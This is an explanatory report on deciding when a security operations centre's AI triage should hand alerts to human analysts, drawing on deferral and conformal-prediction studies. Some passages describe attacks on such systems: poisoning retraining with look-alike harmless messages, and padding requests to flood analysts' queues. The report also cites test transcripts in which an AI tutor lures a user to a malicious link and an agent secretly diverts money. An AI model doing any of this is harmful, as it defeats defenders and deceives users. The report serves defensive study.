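The rule of three works for a process that keeps producing errors at a steady rate, like a machine in a factory. Attackers adapt to what gets through, so a bound from past samples applies only to the mix of cases in those samples. It doesn't cover a new kind of attack, even if auditors checked thousands of older cases and made no mistakes.

Continued auditing can detect a new attack, but perhaps not quickly. Suppose a criminal finds wording that the AI always judges harmless and sends it to 30 employees, who all report it. The AI closes 900 cases that day, including these 30, and auditors check 20 of the 900 at random. If they recognize 83 percent of the threats they see, they have about a 43 percent chance of finding the campaign that day. If the criminal instead sends a single email to the person who pays the invoices, the chance is below 2 percent.

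Attackers can also exploit a SOC's audit results if the AI learns from cases that auditors have confirmed as harmless. A criminal could first send many harmless messages that resemble the planned attack, so that the AI learns to close them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on sorting alerts, finds that the field still lacks a formal, auditable way to feed such results back into detection without creating blind spots that attackers control. Until one exists, a SOC that retrains its AI on audit results should keep some audited cases out of the training data and use them to test each new version.

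## How does a system decide which cases to hand to a person?

An audit finds a missed threat only after the AI has closed the case. Deferral sends a case to a person before the AI closes it, but the system has to choose which cases to defer before anyone knows the right answers.

The simplest method is a confidence threshold. The AI decides every case where its confidence is above a chosen level, such as 90 percent, and hands the rest to a person.

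### Why low confidence is not enough

Suppose a calibrated AI is 70 percent confident in its verdict on each of two reported emails. The first announces a change of bank details, and analysts get such emails right 95 percent of the time because they can phone purchasing. The second has an attachment full of scrambled code, and analysts get those right only 55 percent of the time. If the system hands over every case where the AI is less than 90 percent confident, both emails go to analysts. The chance of a correct verdict rises from 70 to 95 percent on the first email and falls from 70 to 55 percent on the second.

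*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives a medical example. A model is bad at recognizing melanomas that lack pigment, so it passes possible cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognizing them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

A threshold can also lead the AI to keep a case it should hand to a person, such as Dana's email, which it is 95 percent confident is harmless.

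Thresholds also depend on confident answers being right more often than doubtful ones. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves that raising the threshold never lowers accuracy on the remaining cases if and only if no band of confidence is more accurate than the cases above it. This condition failed for film ratings split by date. When confidence was based on the number of past ratings, the condition failed as often as it did when cases were chosen at random, because old ratings describe tastes that have since changed. An AI that has seen thousands of genuine emails from a supplier could likewise trust a fraudulent one on the day someone takes over the supplier's mailbox.

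*Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026) reports that writing out reasoning before the answer interferes with a language model's ability to give a useful confidence score. The paper's training method therefore ends with a separate calibration stage.

### The learning-to-defer rule

Learning to defer replaces the fixed threshold with a comparison between the AI and the person. The system hands over case x when

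P(person is right | x) − c > P(AI is right | x)

Here c is the cost of a review divided by the cost of a wrong verdict. If a review costs $40 and a wrong verdict costs $2,000 on average, c is 0.02. For the email about bank details, 0.95 − 0.02 is 0.93, which is more than 0.70, so the case goes to an analyst. For the email with scrambled code, 0.55 − 0.02 is 0.53, so the AI keeps the case.

This version treats all errors alike. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) also gives a general version in which each kind of error has its own weight, and this matters a lot for Dana's email. Suppose the chance that it is malicious really is 5 percent, and that an analyst who phones purchasing catches 90 percent of malicious emails like this one and wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones.

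1. The analyst is right with probability 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.98, or 97.6 percent. The AI is right with probability 95 percent.
2. If all errors are equally bad, asking is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.026 of an error.
3. Now suppose a missed threat is as bad as four false alarms. Closing the email has an expected cost of 0.05 × 4, or 0.20 false alarms.
4. The analyst's expected cost is 0.05 × 0.10 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.02, or about 0.04 false alarms.
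5. Asking is now worthwhile at any cost below about 0.16 false alarms, six times the earlier limit.

The calculation needs accurate probabilities. In the test by Malik and colleagues, Jev's stated probabilities were off by 16 percentage points on average, and a system with errors that large can't reliably detect a 2.6-point advantage.

### How the rule developed, and how systems learn it

The older idea is the reject option, which Chow analyzed in 1970. The system may decline to answer, with a fixed penalty c for each refusal. It should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − c, or 90 percent if c is 0.1. Madras and colleagues show that the reject option is a special case of learning to defer, in which the person's expected loss is the same on every case. A confidence threshold is therefore the right rule when the person handles every case equally well.

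They replaced the fixed cost with the person's actual performance. Their system learns by minimizing the total of

(1 − s) × (AI's loss) + s × (person's loss)

over all the training cases, where s is 1 if the system hands the case over and 0 if it doesn't. Their experiments used partly synthetic data with simulated decision-makers, because real decisions were hard to obtain.

Mozannar and Sontag proved that comparing probabilities gives the fewest errors when there is no penalty for asking the analyst. They also found a practical training method that leads to this rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model. The method treats "hand over" as a third answer, so the system can label an email harmless, malicious or a case for the analyst. During training, the system gets credit for choosing the third answer whenever the analyst's recorded decision was right.

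In joint training, the AI and the deferral rule learn together. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate the advantage with an AI so simple that it can only separate cases with a straight line. The data contain two groups, and the expert classifies the larger one perfectly. If the AI trains alone, it fits one line to both groups and classifies both poorly. With joint training, it leaves the larger group to the expert and learns to classify the smaller one well. Mozannar and Sontag expect the biggest gains where data or model capacity is limited, so a large language model would probably benefit less. A jointly trained AI may also be a poor substitute for SOC analysts when none are free, because it has learned to leave some cases to them.

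Two-stage training starts with a finished AI and learns only the deferral rule. Madras and colleagues describe a simple version with two thresholds on the AI's threat score. The AI labels cases below the lower threshold harmless and those above the upper one malicious, and a person decides the cases in between. A more flexible version trains a second model to predict when the person will be right, then compares that prediction with the AI's confidence. Most SOCs buy their AI instead of training it, so they would have to use a two-stage method.

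Either approach needs past cases with both the correct answer and a person's decision to learn where people do better than the AI. A SOC has fewer of these than the size of its logs implies. Under full review, analysts see the AI's verdict before they decide. Bono's analysts caught fewer of the AI's misses when they saw its verdict first, so logs from full review would understate what analysts can do on their own. Under AI-first triage, the logs contain no human decisions on the cases the AI closed.

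Random audits can fill this gap if auditors record a quick first judgment before they investigate further. The first judgment counts as the human decision, and the full investigation shows whether it was right. But this takes a lot of cases. If analysts are right about 85 percent of the time on one kind of email, the SOC needs about 200 examples to estimate that rate to within five points. For 20 kinds of email, it needs about 4,000.

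Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, which makes the data easier to collect but hides differences in expertise, such as one analyst knowing the suppliers and another knowing malware. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) covers methods that choose among several experts. These methods need a record of each expert's past decisions, and the records go out of date as analysts learn or leave. *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* warns that a badly fitted deferral rule can put the whole arrangement at risk, and proposes letting the rule give an uncertain answer.

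### Error budgets for closing and escalating

A SOC that can't estimate how good its analysts are on each case can at least limit the AI's own errors. *Dual-Threshold Conformal Deferral for Trustworthy Security Alert Triage*, a July 2026 preprint, sets separate limits on the share of threats that the system closes automatically and the share of harmless alerts that it escalates automatically. Analysts get everything between the two thresholds.

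The method uses conformal prediction, which sets thresholds with a known error rate from past labeled cases. For a closing budget of 1 percent, the SOC ranks n past threats by the AI's threat score. It then calculates k = 0.01 × (n + 1), rounded down, and closes only alerts that score below the kth-lowest threat. With 999 past threats, k is 10. The 999 scores divide the range of possible scores into 1,000 intervals, and a new threat from the same mix as the old ones is equally likely to fall in any of them. Ten of the intervals are below the threshold, so the chance of closing the new threat is 1 percent.

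With fewer than 99 past threats, k is zero and the system can't close anything at this budget. Bono's sample of 11 malicious emails would be far too small. The preprint's system likewise stops automating when the data can't support the guarantee.

In a simulated security operations center, the system was allowed to wrongly close 1 percent of threats and wrongly escalate 1 percent of harmless alerts. It decided 73.7 percent of alerts automatically, closing 1.01 percent of the threats and escalating 0.99 percent of the harmless alerts. It sent the remaining 26 percent to analysts, and about half of those were threats.

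The guarantee is an average over all kinds of attack, so the system could close every example of a rare kind and stay within budget. It also doesn't cover the number of alerts analysts will receive. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) recommends measuring that number on a separate audit sample, along with the error rate among the automatic decisions.

Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, shows that such a guarantee can mean little. The share of all alerts that a system decides wrongly is the share it decides multiplied by its error rate on those. A system that decides 1 percent of alerts and gets every one wrong therefore meets a 1 percent limit, and so does a system that decides nothing. In one of Li's early runs, a classifier met its target this way, although it didn't do so again when retrained. Li recommends setting a minimum share of automatic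 decisions alongside the error limit.

Deferral also only gives a person the chance to correct an error. In the simulated SOC, analysts would receive about 129 threats for every 1,000 alerts. If they missed 17 percent of these, as Bono's unaided analysts did with the planted emails, they would miss about 22 threats, while the AI would close fewer than ten threats. Most of the misses would then come from the analysts' decisions, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

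### When the data shift

Like the bound from an audit, the guarantee holds only for threats that resemble past ones. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) tested this on requests to websites. It left one family of attacks at a time out of the data used to train the detectors and set the thresholds, then measured how many attacks from that family the system closed with a closing budget of 5 percent.

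ModernBERT, a small language model, was trained on attack families other than path traversal, which tricks a website into opening files outside the folder it is supposed to use. The model closed only 1.2 percent of attacks from the families it was trained on, but 65 percent of path traversal attacks. The SOC could not have predicted this from the model's performance on known attacks.

Jev did much better, closing at most 2.5 percent of any left-out family. Nobody had trained it on the test's known attacks, so it wasn't tuned to only those. But its training data is undisclosed and may include these well-known attacks. On 423 exploits for recently disclosed vulnerabilities, Jev's rule closed about 5 percent overall but 23 percent of those that bypass a login. For Clef, a similar model from Cloudflare, the figures were 7 and 47 percent. Requests that bypass a login often look like ordinary use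 of the site, much as Dana's email looks like ordinary business.

Resetting the thresholds on newer data restores the guarantee, but it can mean handing most alerts to a person. The July preprint reports on four classifiers trained on network traffic from one dataset and tested on another. After recalibration with labeled examples from the second dataset, the worst-affected classifiers deferred 79 to 99 percent of alerts. A SOC using one of these classifiers would again be close to reviewing every alert. It would also need labeled examples of the new attacks, which it won't have on the first day of a campaign.

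Disagreement between models can guide auditors, but it doesn't solve this problem. Kisielewicz and colleagues found that, for the same number of harmless requests sent onward, no pair of models caught significantly more of the held-out attacks than the better model in the pair did alone.

An attacker can also exploit deferral to waste the defenders' time. Adding about 3,000 characters of meaningless data to harmless requests made Clef send 97 percent of them onward, at a threshold where it normally sends about 5 percent. If people have to examine those requests, an attacker could use a simple script to fill their queue and delay their review of the real attack. *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026) develops both attacks on deferral systems and defenses against them.

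### A test on security alerts

*Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) presents learning to defer with human feedback (L2DHF), a deferral system that keeps learning while it runs.

A group of four classifiers rates each alert as critical, high, medium, low or normal. A second program, the deferral agent, then accepts the rating or sends the alert to an analyst. It earns points for sending an alert that the classifiers rated wrongly, with more points for more serious alerts, and loses points for sending one they rated correctly. The system stores the analyst's answers and reuses them when an identical alert arrives.

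The researchers tested L2DHF on two public collections of network traffic, UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017. They simulated 12 weeks of work, with about 400 alerts an hour and one analyst who had 48 minutes of each hour to review them. They compared L2DHF with the classifiers alone and with a confidence threshold that deferred an alert unless at least three of the four classifiers agreed. They also compared it with the deferral agent without the classifiers' rankings, which left most alerts unranked.

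The table shows the share of critical alerts each system ranked correctly. The last row combines the published figures for the alerts L2DHF's agent processed and those it didn't get to.

| System | UNSW-NB15 | CICIDS2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers alone | 84% | 62% |
| Confidence threshold | 86% | 60% |
| L2DHF, processed alerts only | 98% | 100% |
| L2DHF, all critical alerts | about 98% | about 86% |

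The perfect score on CICIDS2017 excludes the 37 percent of critical alerts that the analyst didn't have time to review, which kept the rankings the classifiers gave them. A gain from 62 to about 86 percent is still large. The threshold did not improve results on critical alerts in that dataset, probably because the classifiers often agreed on the same wrong answer.

However, the study simulated the analyst by using the dataset's correct label as the answer, so every deferred alert got the right ranking. A real analyst would rank some alerts wrongly, and L2DHF would then store those mistakes and repeat them on identical alerts. Jalalvand and colleagues acknowledge both problems and explain that training such a system with real analysts would take up weeks of the analysts' time.

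Assuming a perfect analyst also removes the difference between learning to defer and the reject option, because if the person is always right, only the AI's chance of error matters. L2DHF's agent learned to predict the classifiers' mistakes better than a simple vote did, but the results don't show that it could tell emails that analysts handle well from those they handle badly.

The UNSW-NB15 test was also easier because the classifiers made no mistakes on normal alerts. The researchers therefore didn't send alerts ranked normal to the deferral agent, which freed the analyst's time for serious alerts. But a working SOC can't know that its AI is always right about the alerts it calls harmless.

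### Asking for information instead of a decision

Even with perfect estimates, a deferral rule wastes information because it uses either the AI's answer or the person's and discards the other. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) show how large this loss can be in *To Ask or Not to Ask*. In their example, four equally likely answers depend on two yes-or-no facts, and the AI knows one fact while the person knows the other.

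In Dana's case, the AI might test whether the link steals passwords, while someone in purchasing knows whether the supplier has changed banks. Suppose each of the four combinations calls for a different response. The AI and the person can each rule out two of the four and have to guess between the other two, so each is right half the time. A deferral rule that picks one of them is also right only half the time, but a model that has both facts is right every time.

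Their alternative, learning to ask, uses two models. The standard model sees only the case, and the enriched model also sees what the person contributes, such as a fact, a probability or a written note. The system asks for input when

(standard model's expected loss) − (enriched model's expected loss) > τ

The value of τ depends on how often the system can ask people for input. If people have time for 10 percent of cases, the organization sets τ so that the system asks about the 10 percent where their input should help most. Ordinary deferral is the special case in which the person gives a verdict and the enriched model repeats it.

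This means the AI combines the evidence, rather than the person. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment combined evidence badly, and an enriched model could learn from past cases to do it better. Having the AI do this could also save time in a SOC, because someone in purchasing can say whether a supplier has changed banks without judging the whole email.

The evidence so far is modest. Pugnana and colleagues tested the method on about 4,400 chest X-rays, each labeled for four conditions by at least three physicians, and used those labels to simulate the experts. Learning to ask did no better than deferral when the simulated expert gave only a verdict of healthy or not. When the expert instead gave the share of physicians who saw each condition, learning to ask was up to 5 percentage points more accurate.

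That comparison gives learning to ask an advantage, because the richer input pools the views of several physicians while the verdict represents only one, so some of the gain may have come from the extra physicians. The method also had to ask about at least 95 percent of the X-rays to beat both the expert alone and the AI alone, and asking that often would save a SOC very little work.

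## How much accuracy does deferral recover as models improve?

A deferral rule can raise accuracy above the AI's own by at most the share of cases where the AI is wrong and the person is right. This share is the complementarity ceiling. To reach it, the rule would have to hand over all of those cases and none where the AI is right and the person is wrong. The system would then fail only where both are wrong.

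Better models lower the ceiling because they leave fewer errors to correct. They also make the remaining errors harder to find.

### The ceiling and how hard it is to reach

A real rule also hands over some cases that the AI had right and the person gets wrong, so

gain = (share handed over where only the person is right) − (share handed over where only the AI is right)

The table shows what happens in 10,000 cases as the AI improves. It uses the analyst from the override example, who is right on 85 percent of cases and whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. The last column, which is the third divided by the second, shows how many times more likely the rule must be to hand over a case the analyst would correct than one the analyst would spoil.

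| AI accuracy | Only the analyst is right | Only the AI is right | Selectivity needed to gain anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2,125 | 1,125 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 850 | 1,350 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 425 | 1,425 | 3.4 |
| 99% | 85 | 1,485 | 17.5 |

Handing even random cases to people would improve accuracy when the AI is 75 percent accurate. When the AI is 99 percent accurate, deferral can add at most 0.85 percentage points, and the rule for choosing which cases to hand over has to be very good to add anything.

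People and models also tend to fail on the same cases, as *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* found in forecasting, which lowers the ceiling further. If the analyst were right on only half of the cases the 95-percent-accurate AI gets wrong, the ceiling would drop from 4.25 points to 2.5, and the selectivity needed would rise to 5.

### When a person beats the AI's own probability

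*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) measures how much of the possible gain a deferral rule recovers in fact-checking. Two of the three economists also worked on the chest X-ray experiment with radiologists. For this study, they recruited ordinary American adults online to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true.

The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, without web access. It gave each statement a probability of being true, and the researchers calibrated these probabilities by sorting them into 200 bands and replacing each with the actual share of true statements in its band. Participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance to win $20 that increased with the accuracy of their stated probabilities.

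Call the AI's calibrated probability x. The researchers define V(x) as the probability that a person answers correctly after seeing x. The deferral rule then follows in a few steps:

1. If x is 0.9 and the AI decides alone, it answers "true" and is right 90 percent of the time. If x is 0.2, it answers "false" and is right 80 percent of the time.
2. The AI alone is therefore right with probability max(x, 1 − x).
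3. A person who sees x is right with probability V(x).
4. The system should let the AI decide when max(x, 1 − x) is greater than V(x), and hand the case over when it is smaller.

The rule gives cases to the AI only because real people depart from its confident answers too often.

The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on x, not on how the system chose the case or worded the score. If that holds, researchers can measure V once and predict any deferral rule's accuracy without testing the rule on people.

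In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and saw the AI's probability for every statement. When that probability was 0.5, people were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the AI. They did worse than the AI when the probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, so the best rule was to hand people the statements between those two values.

### What the five policies achieved

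In the second stage, held in September 2024, 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each of five policies. The table compares the accuracy that Agarwal and colleagues measured with the accuracy they expected based on the first stage.

| Who decides | What people see | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, people otherwise | AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | Only the average for the cases handed over | 74.8% | 74.7% |
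| People decide every case | AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide every case | One of three probability levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide every case | Only the overall share of true statements | 67.3% | 68.9% |

GPT-4o alone was right 73.3 percent of the time. Having people decide every case with its help lowered accuracy by 1 point, while the best deferral rule raised it by 1.6 points. Deferral also cut the average time people spent per statement from 45 seconds to about 20, counting the statements nobody looked at.

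Showing people the AI's probability for the cases it handed over raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. If security work is similar, a SOC could hide the AI's answer on deferred cases and lose little accuracy.

The gain of 1.6 points is far below the most that deferral could have gained. People without the AI's help were right 68.9 percent of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated to GPT-4o's, they would have been right and GPT-4o wrong on about 18 percent of all statements, so deferral could have gained at most about 18 points. Their judgments were weakly correlated with the AI's, so the true maximum was probably somewhat lower, but the rule still recovered only around a tenth of it.

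A more sophisticated rule wouldn't have recovered much more accuracy. The researchers built a statistical model that combined each person's stated probability with the AI's, and it was 75.3 percent accurate. When the person and the AI disagreed, their stated confidence was often a poor guide to which was right. For example, 16 percent of the statements that people called definitely true were false.

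A SOC would have to change the rule before using it, because the experiment treated missed threats and false alarms as equally bad. If a missed threat is as bad as four false alarms, the AI's hardest decisions are on emails with about a 20 percent chance of being malicious, rather than 50 percent. The SOC would also need to replace V(x) with the expected loss from an analyst's decision at each x.

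### From GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol

In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, using web search. They combined Sol's probabilities for 5,000 of the statements with the V(x) they had measured in July 2024, rather than running the experiment again.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
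| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide every case, seeing the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best deferral rule | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases best handed to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |
| Gain from deferral over AI alone, before rounding | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |

Out of 1,000 statements, people working with GPT-4o would decide 455 and add about 23 correct answers, or one for every 20 decisions. With Sol, they would decide 139 and add about four, or one for every 35. Most of the statements they would decide with Sol are near the edges of the 0.33 to 0.69 range, where people are barely more accurate than the AI.

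Having people decide all 5,000 statements would be almost a point more accurate than relying on GPT-4o, but 3.4 points less accurate than relying on Sol, the better model. That loss is several times what the best deferral rule would gain with Sol.

The 0.4 figure may be too high. Participants could search the web while GPT-4o worked offline, so some of their advantage on doubtful statements presumably came from looking things up. Sol has already searched, so the statements it still rates at 50 percent are probably harder than those GPT-4o rated at 50 percent. People might get fewer than 62 percent of Sol's doubtful statements right. The estimate for GPT-4o is also higher than the 1.6 points measured in the live experiment.

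Faulty labels complicate the comparison too. The researchers checked 20 statements where Sol disagreed with the database's official answer. The official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them, and Sol was wrong in the other eight. If that proportion held throughout, Sol's real error rate would be about 5 percent instead of 13.6, and deferral could raise accuracy by only about 5 points even if people corrected every mistake. Because the sample is so small, the real error rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 8 percent.

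A SOC that scores its AI against analysts' past verdicts has the same problem. As the AI becomes more accurate than the analysts, more of its recorded errors will be the analysts' mistakes. A deferral rule trained on those records would learn to hand analysts cases that the AI had judged correctly.

An older simulation found a similar decline. In *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*, Fügener, Walzner and Gupta used data from a 2019 experiment in which people sorted images into ten categories, with or without advice from an image classifier. They worked out the best way to divide the images among the AI, people, and people with AI advice, and compared it with having one person label each image. When the AI was weaker than people, the best division improved accuracy by 6.8 points, while full automation lowered it by 8.2. When the AI was stronger, the best division improved accuracy by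 25.6 points and full automation by 25.9. The best division added nothing to the stronger AI even though it could assign several people to one image, which a busy SOC couldn't do.

### Nine sources of questions, including deception

Confidence might be a better guide on tasks other than fact-checking. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested deferral on questions from nine sources. The questions covered reading comprehension, logic puzzles, graduate-level science and facts that take a web search to find. Three of the sources were collections of transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone or secretly sabotaging its task, and participants judged whether its behavior was suspicious.

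The AI was GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. It answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. A pool of 420 crowd workers gave at least three answers to each question, and the researchers again took the majority. They left one source out of the deferral tests because the AI was right on 98 percent of its questions.

On the remaining 952 test questions, the AI scored 68.9 percent and people 49.9 percent. The best deferral rule scored 69.3 percent, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four questions. The researchers estimate that a study of this size would detect such a small gain only 5.4 percent of the time, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

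Deferral could have gained at most 8.9 percent of questions. That limit would have been about 15 percent if people's mistakes had been unrelated to the AI's, but many questions the AI got wrong were also hard for people. Deferral recovered less than a twentieth of the possible gain.

The AI's confidence failed to identify which questions to defer to people. Where its confidence was low, people often did no better. On 122 of the questions where it was least confident, the AI was right 37.7 percent of the time and people's majority answer was right 35.2 percent of the time. Knowing which of the two to trust on each question would have raised accuracy to 53.3 percent, but low confidence showed only that a question was hard, not whether people could answer it.

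On the deception transcripts, confidence didn't even identify the AI's mistakes. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence only about half the time, no better than chance. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of calculating or calibrating confidence, and none did noticeably better. Calibration can't fix this, because it adjusts the scores without adding information about which answers are wrong. Before using confidence to decide what analysts see, a SOC should therefore check whether its AI is less confident when it misses a threat.

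#### Two candidate answers

The researchers also tried helping people with the low-confidence questions. In one version, participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the AI's 37.7 percent.

Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right, but by 5.3 on questions it got wrong, a difference that could be chance. When the AI was wrong, they adopted its suggestion 61 percent of the time. They also tended to favor the first suggestion when the second was correct. Across the full test, deferral gained 0.4 points with or without this kind of help.

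#### Splitting the question

In another version, GPT-5-mini broke each question into about nine smaller ones and answered them. It sent a person the ones where its confidence was below 80 percent, about a fifth of them, and then combined all the answers. This worked for questions people could settle one fact at a time. On the web-search questions, accuracy was 55 percent, compared with 45 percent for people working alone.

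Accuracy was zero on the deception transcripts. In one transcript, an AI tutor talked about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split this into ten questions about topics like weeds and groundcover, none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorized account, and the smaller questions were about spreadsheet columns and payment checks.

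This part of the test included only 17 deception transcripts, but a SOC could fail in the same way. If it split Dana's email into separate checks of the sender, the link and the attachment, it could get a correct answer to each and never ask why a supplier would need her password.

#### Choosing by type of threat

The results on one of the deception sources, a set of chats in which an assistant may be trying to manipulate the user, offer some hope for a different kind of rule. People scored 83.3 percent and the AI scored 81.7, but they rarely made the same mistakes. People caught attempts to coax out information such as a researcher's email address, while the AI caught technical threats such as suspicious links.

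This suggests choosing cases by type of threat instead of by confidence. But Xu and colleagues noticed the pattern after the fact, and the AI was wrong on only 15 of the 100 chats, so a SOC would need to test the rule on new cases.

The study's overall result may not carry over to a SOC with trained analysts and a stronger model. Trained analysts could correct more of the AI's mistakes than the crowd workers did, which would raise the maximum accuracy that deferral can recover. A stronger model would leave fewer mistakes to correct.

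### Would analysts who know their own network do better?

Crowd workers and GPT-4o judged statements about public facts. But an analyst may know things that no model can work out from the alert alone, such as that a server is being replaced this week or that a supplier never sends links. Analysts in the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied used this kind of knowledge to close alerts that the AI had labeled uncertain.

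Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) ran a more formal test in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, using data from 2,893 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors often assess such patients with a risk score based on nine facts, such as whether the patient has liver disease. The researchers grouped patients who matched on all nine, so any algorithm using only those facts would have to treat everyone in a group alike. Within the groups, doctors' decisions to admit patients still gave some indication of who would suffer a serious problem, so the doctors must have used information beyond the nine facts.

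The physicians didn't need to be more accurate than the algorithm for their extra information to be useful, and the algorithm's risk scores were highly competitive with their judgments. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) develops a statistical test for this kind of information, applies it to the same medical problem, and argues for keeping experts involved even when an algorithm easily outperforms them.

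But a current model could read far more than nine facts. Given the full medical record, it might pick up some of what the physicians noticed, though not what they learned by examining the patient. Alur and colleagues also compared the physicians with simple decision trees and still found extra information in the physicians' judgments. Neither comparison shows how much a physician would add to a leading language model.

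An organization can also give some of its private knowledge to the AI. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes a system that does this with alerts from a real SOC. A language model uses analysts' past decisions to write a guide for sorting later alerts. It keeps revising the guide to close more harmless alerts, but accepts a final version only if that version catches every threat in the past cases.

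On alerts about possible theft of Windows password data, the model agreed with analysts' past decisions 21.7 percent of the time without the guide and 90.7 percent with it, a sign that the work depended heavily on local practice. On later alerts, agreement fell to 53.7 percent with the guide, about the same as without it, although the guide raised recall from 83 to 100 percent.

The guide worked better on phishing. Among 150 later alerts, it let the AI close about 28 of the 84 harmless ones, compared with about nine without it, and the AI missed none of the 66 threats. Analysts' private knowledge can therefore make the AI more accurate, which reduces the most that deferral could add. But the guide goes out of date as the organization and its attackers change, so analysts may keep an advantage on whatever has changed since the last update.

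The study can't show how large that advantage is. Chen and colleagues used the analysts' own decisions as the correct answers, so the analysts were right by definition.

Expertise also changes how people use the AI's advice. If a person's own judgment and the AI's were independent, an ideal reasoner would give each a weight of 1. In the estimates Agarwal and colleagues compare, the radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.87 and the AI's prediction only 0.26, while the amateur fact-checkers gave their own judgment 1.6 and the AI's 0.8. Like the radiologists, analysts may know their own limits better than crowd workers do but give the AI's advice too little weight, which is a reason to hand them only cases where they have something to add.

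None of these studies measured what a current model would gain by handing alerts to analysts who know the network. Even a small gain in accuracy could be worth having. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 reports in the invented queue mention new bank details, and the AI misses four threats among them and raises two false alarms. The SOC sends all 50 to an analyst who phones purchasing and makes only one mistake, a false alarm. Accuracy rises by half a percentage point, about as much as in the Sol estimate, but recall rises from 90 to 94 percent, and the analyst checks only one report in 20.

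A SOC can look for groups of cases like this with a version of the physicians' test. It would collect alerts that look the same to the AI, have analysts judge them without seeing its answer, and compare their judgments with the results of a full investigation. If analysts can tell the threats from the harmless alerts within a group, they know something the AI doesn't. Otherwise, sending them that kind of alert would take up their time without making decisions more accurate.

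## When do structured second opinions beat a person checking the AI's answer?

A second-opinion protocol uses both the AI and a person on each case, whereas a deferral rule picks one of them. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analyze one of the simplest such protocols, the hybrid confirmation tree. An analyst judges the case without seeing the AI's answer. If the analyst and the AI agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, the tie-breaker, judges the case and gives the final answer.

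If the analyst finds the change of bank details in Dana's email suspicious and disagrees with the AI, a tie-breaker also reviews the email and might phone purchasing. But if the analyst trusts the email because the supplier's address is genuine, they agree with the AI and the case closes without anyone else looking at it.

Under full review, one person has to decide whether to trust the AI's answer when it contradicts their own, while in the tree, people only have to judge the email.

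### When the tree beats the AI alone

Let h be the probability that a person is right and m the probability that the AI is right. Suppose that there are two possible answers, that the analyst and the tie-breaker are equally accurate, and that nobody's mistakes are related to anyone else's. The tree gives the right answer in three situations:

1. The analyst and the AI are both right. The probability is hm.
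2. The analyst is right, the AI is wrong and the tie-breaker is right. The probability is h(1 − m)h.
3. The analyst is wrong, the AI is right and the tie-breaker is right. The probability is (1 − h)mh.

These add up to an accuracy of

h[2m + h − 2hm]

The comparison with the AI alone is easier to see from the cases where the tree changes the AI's answer. This happens only when both people contradict the AI. They correct an AI error with probability (1 − m)h² and spoil a right answer with probability m(1 − h)². The tree is therefore more accurate than the AI when (1 − m)h² is larger than m(1 − h)², which means

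m < h² / (h² + (1 − h)²)

The right-hand side is the probability that two people who agree with each other are right. So the tree helps as long as two agreeing people are more reliable than the AI.

An analyst who is right 85 percent of the time, and whose answer always replaces the AI's, corrects 85 percent of the AI's errors but spoils 15 percent of its right answers. If a second, equally accurate person must independently agree before the AI is overridden, these shares fall to 72 percent and 2 percent. In the override arithmetic, the share of errors corrected (c) is then h² and the share of right answers spoiled (w) is (1 − h)², where h is each person's accuracy.

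| Accuracy of each person | Tree beats the AI if the AI's accuracy is below | Tree's accuracy with a 90% AI | With a 95% AI | With a 99% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84.5% | 86.8% | 88.9% | 90.6% |
| 80% | 94.1% | 92.8% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| 85% | 97.0% | 95.2% | 96.5% | 97.5% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 97.2% | 98.1% | 98.8% |

When analysts are right 70 percent of the time and the AI is right 90 percent of the time, the tree scores 86.8 percent, about three points below the AI alone. When analysts are right 85 percent of the time and the AI 95 percent, the tree beats the AI alone by 1.5 points. With the same analysts and an AI that is right 99 percent of the time, the tree would do worse than the AI alone.

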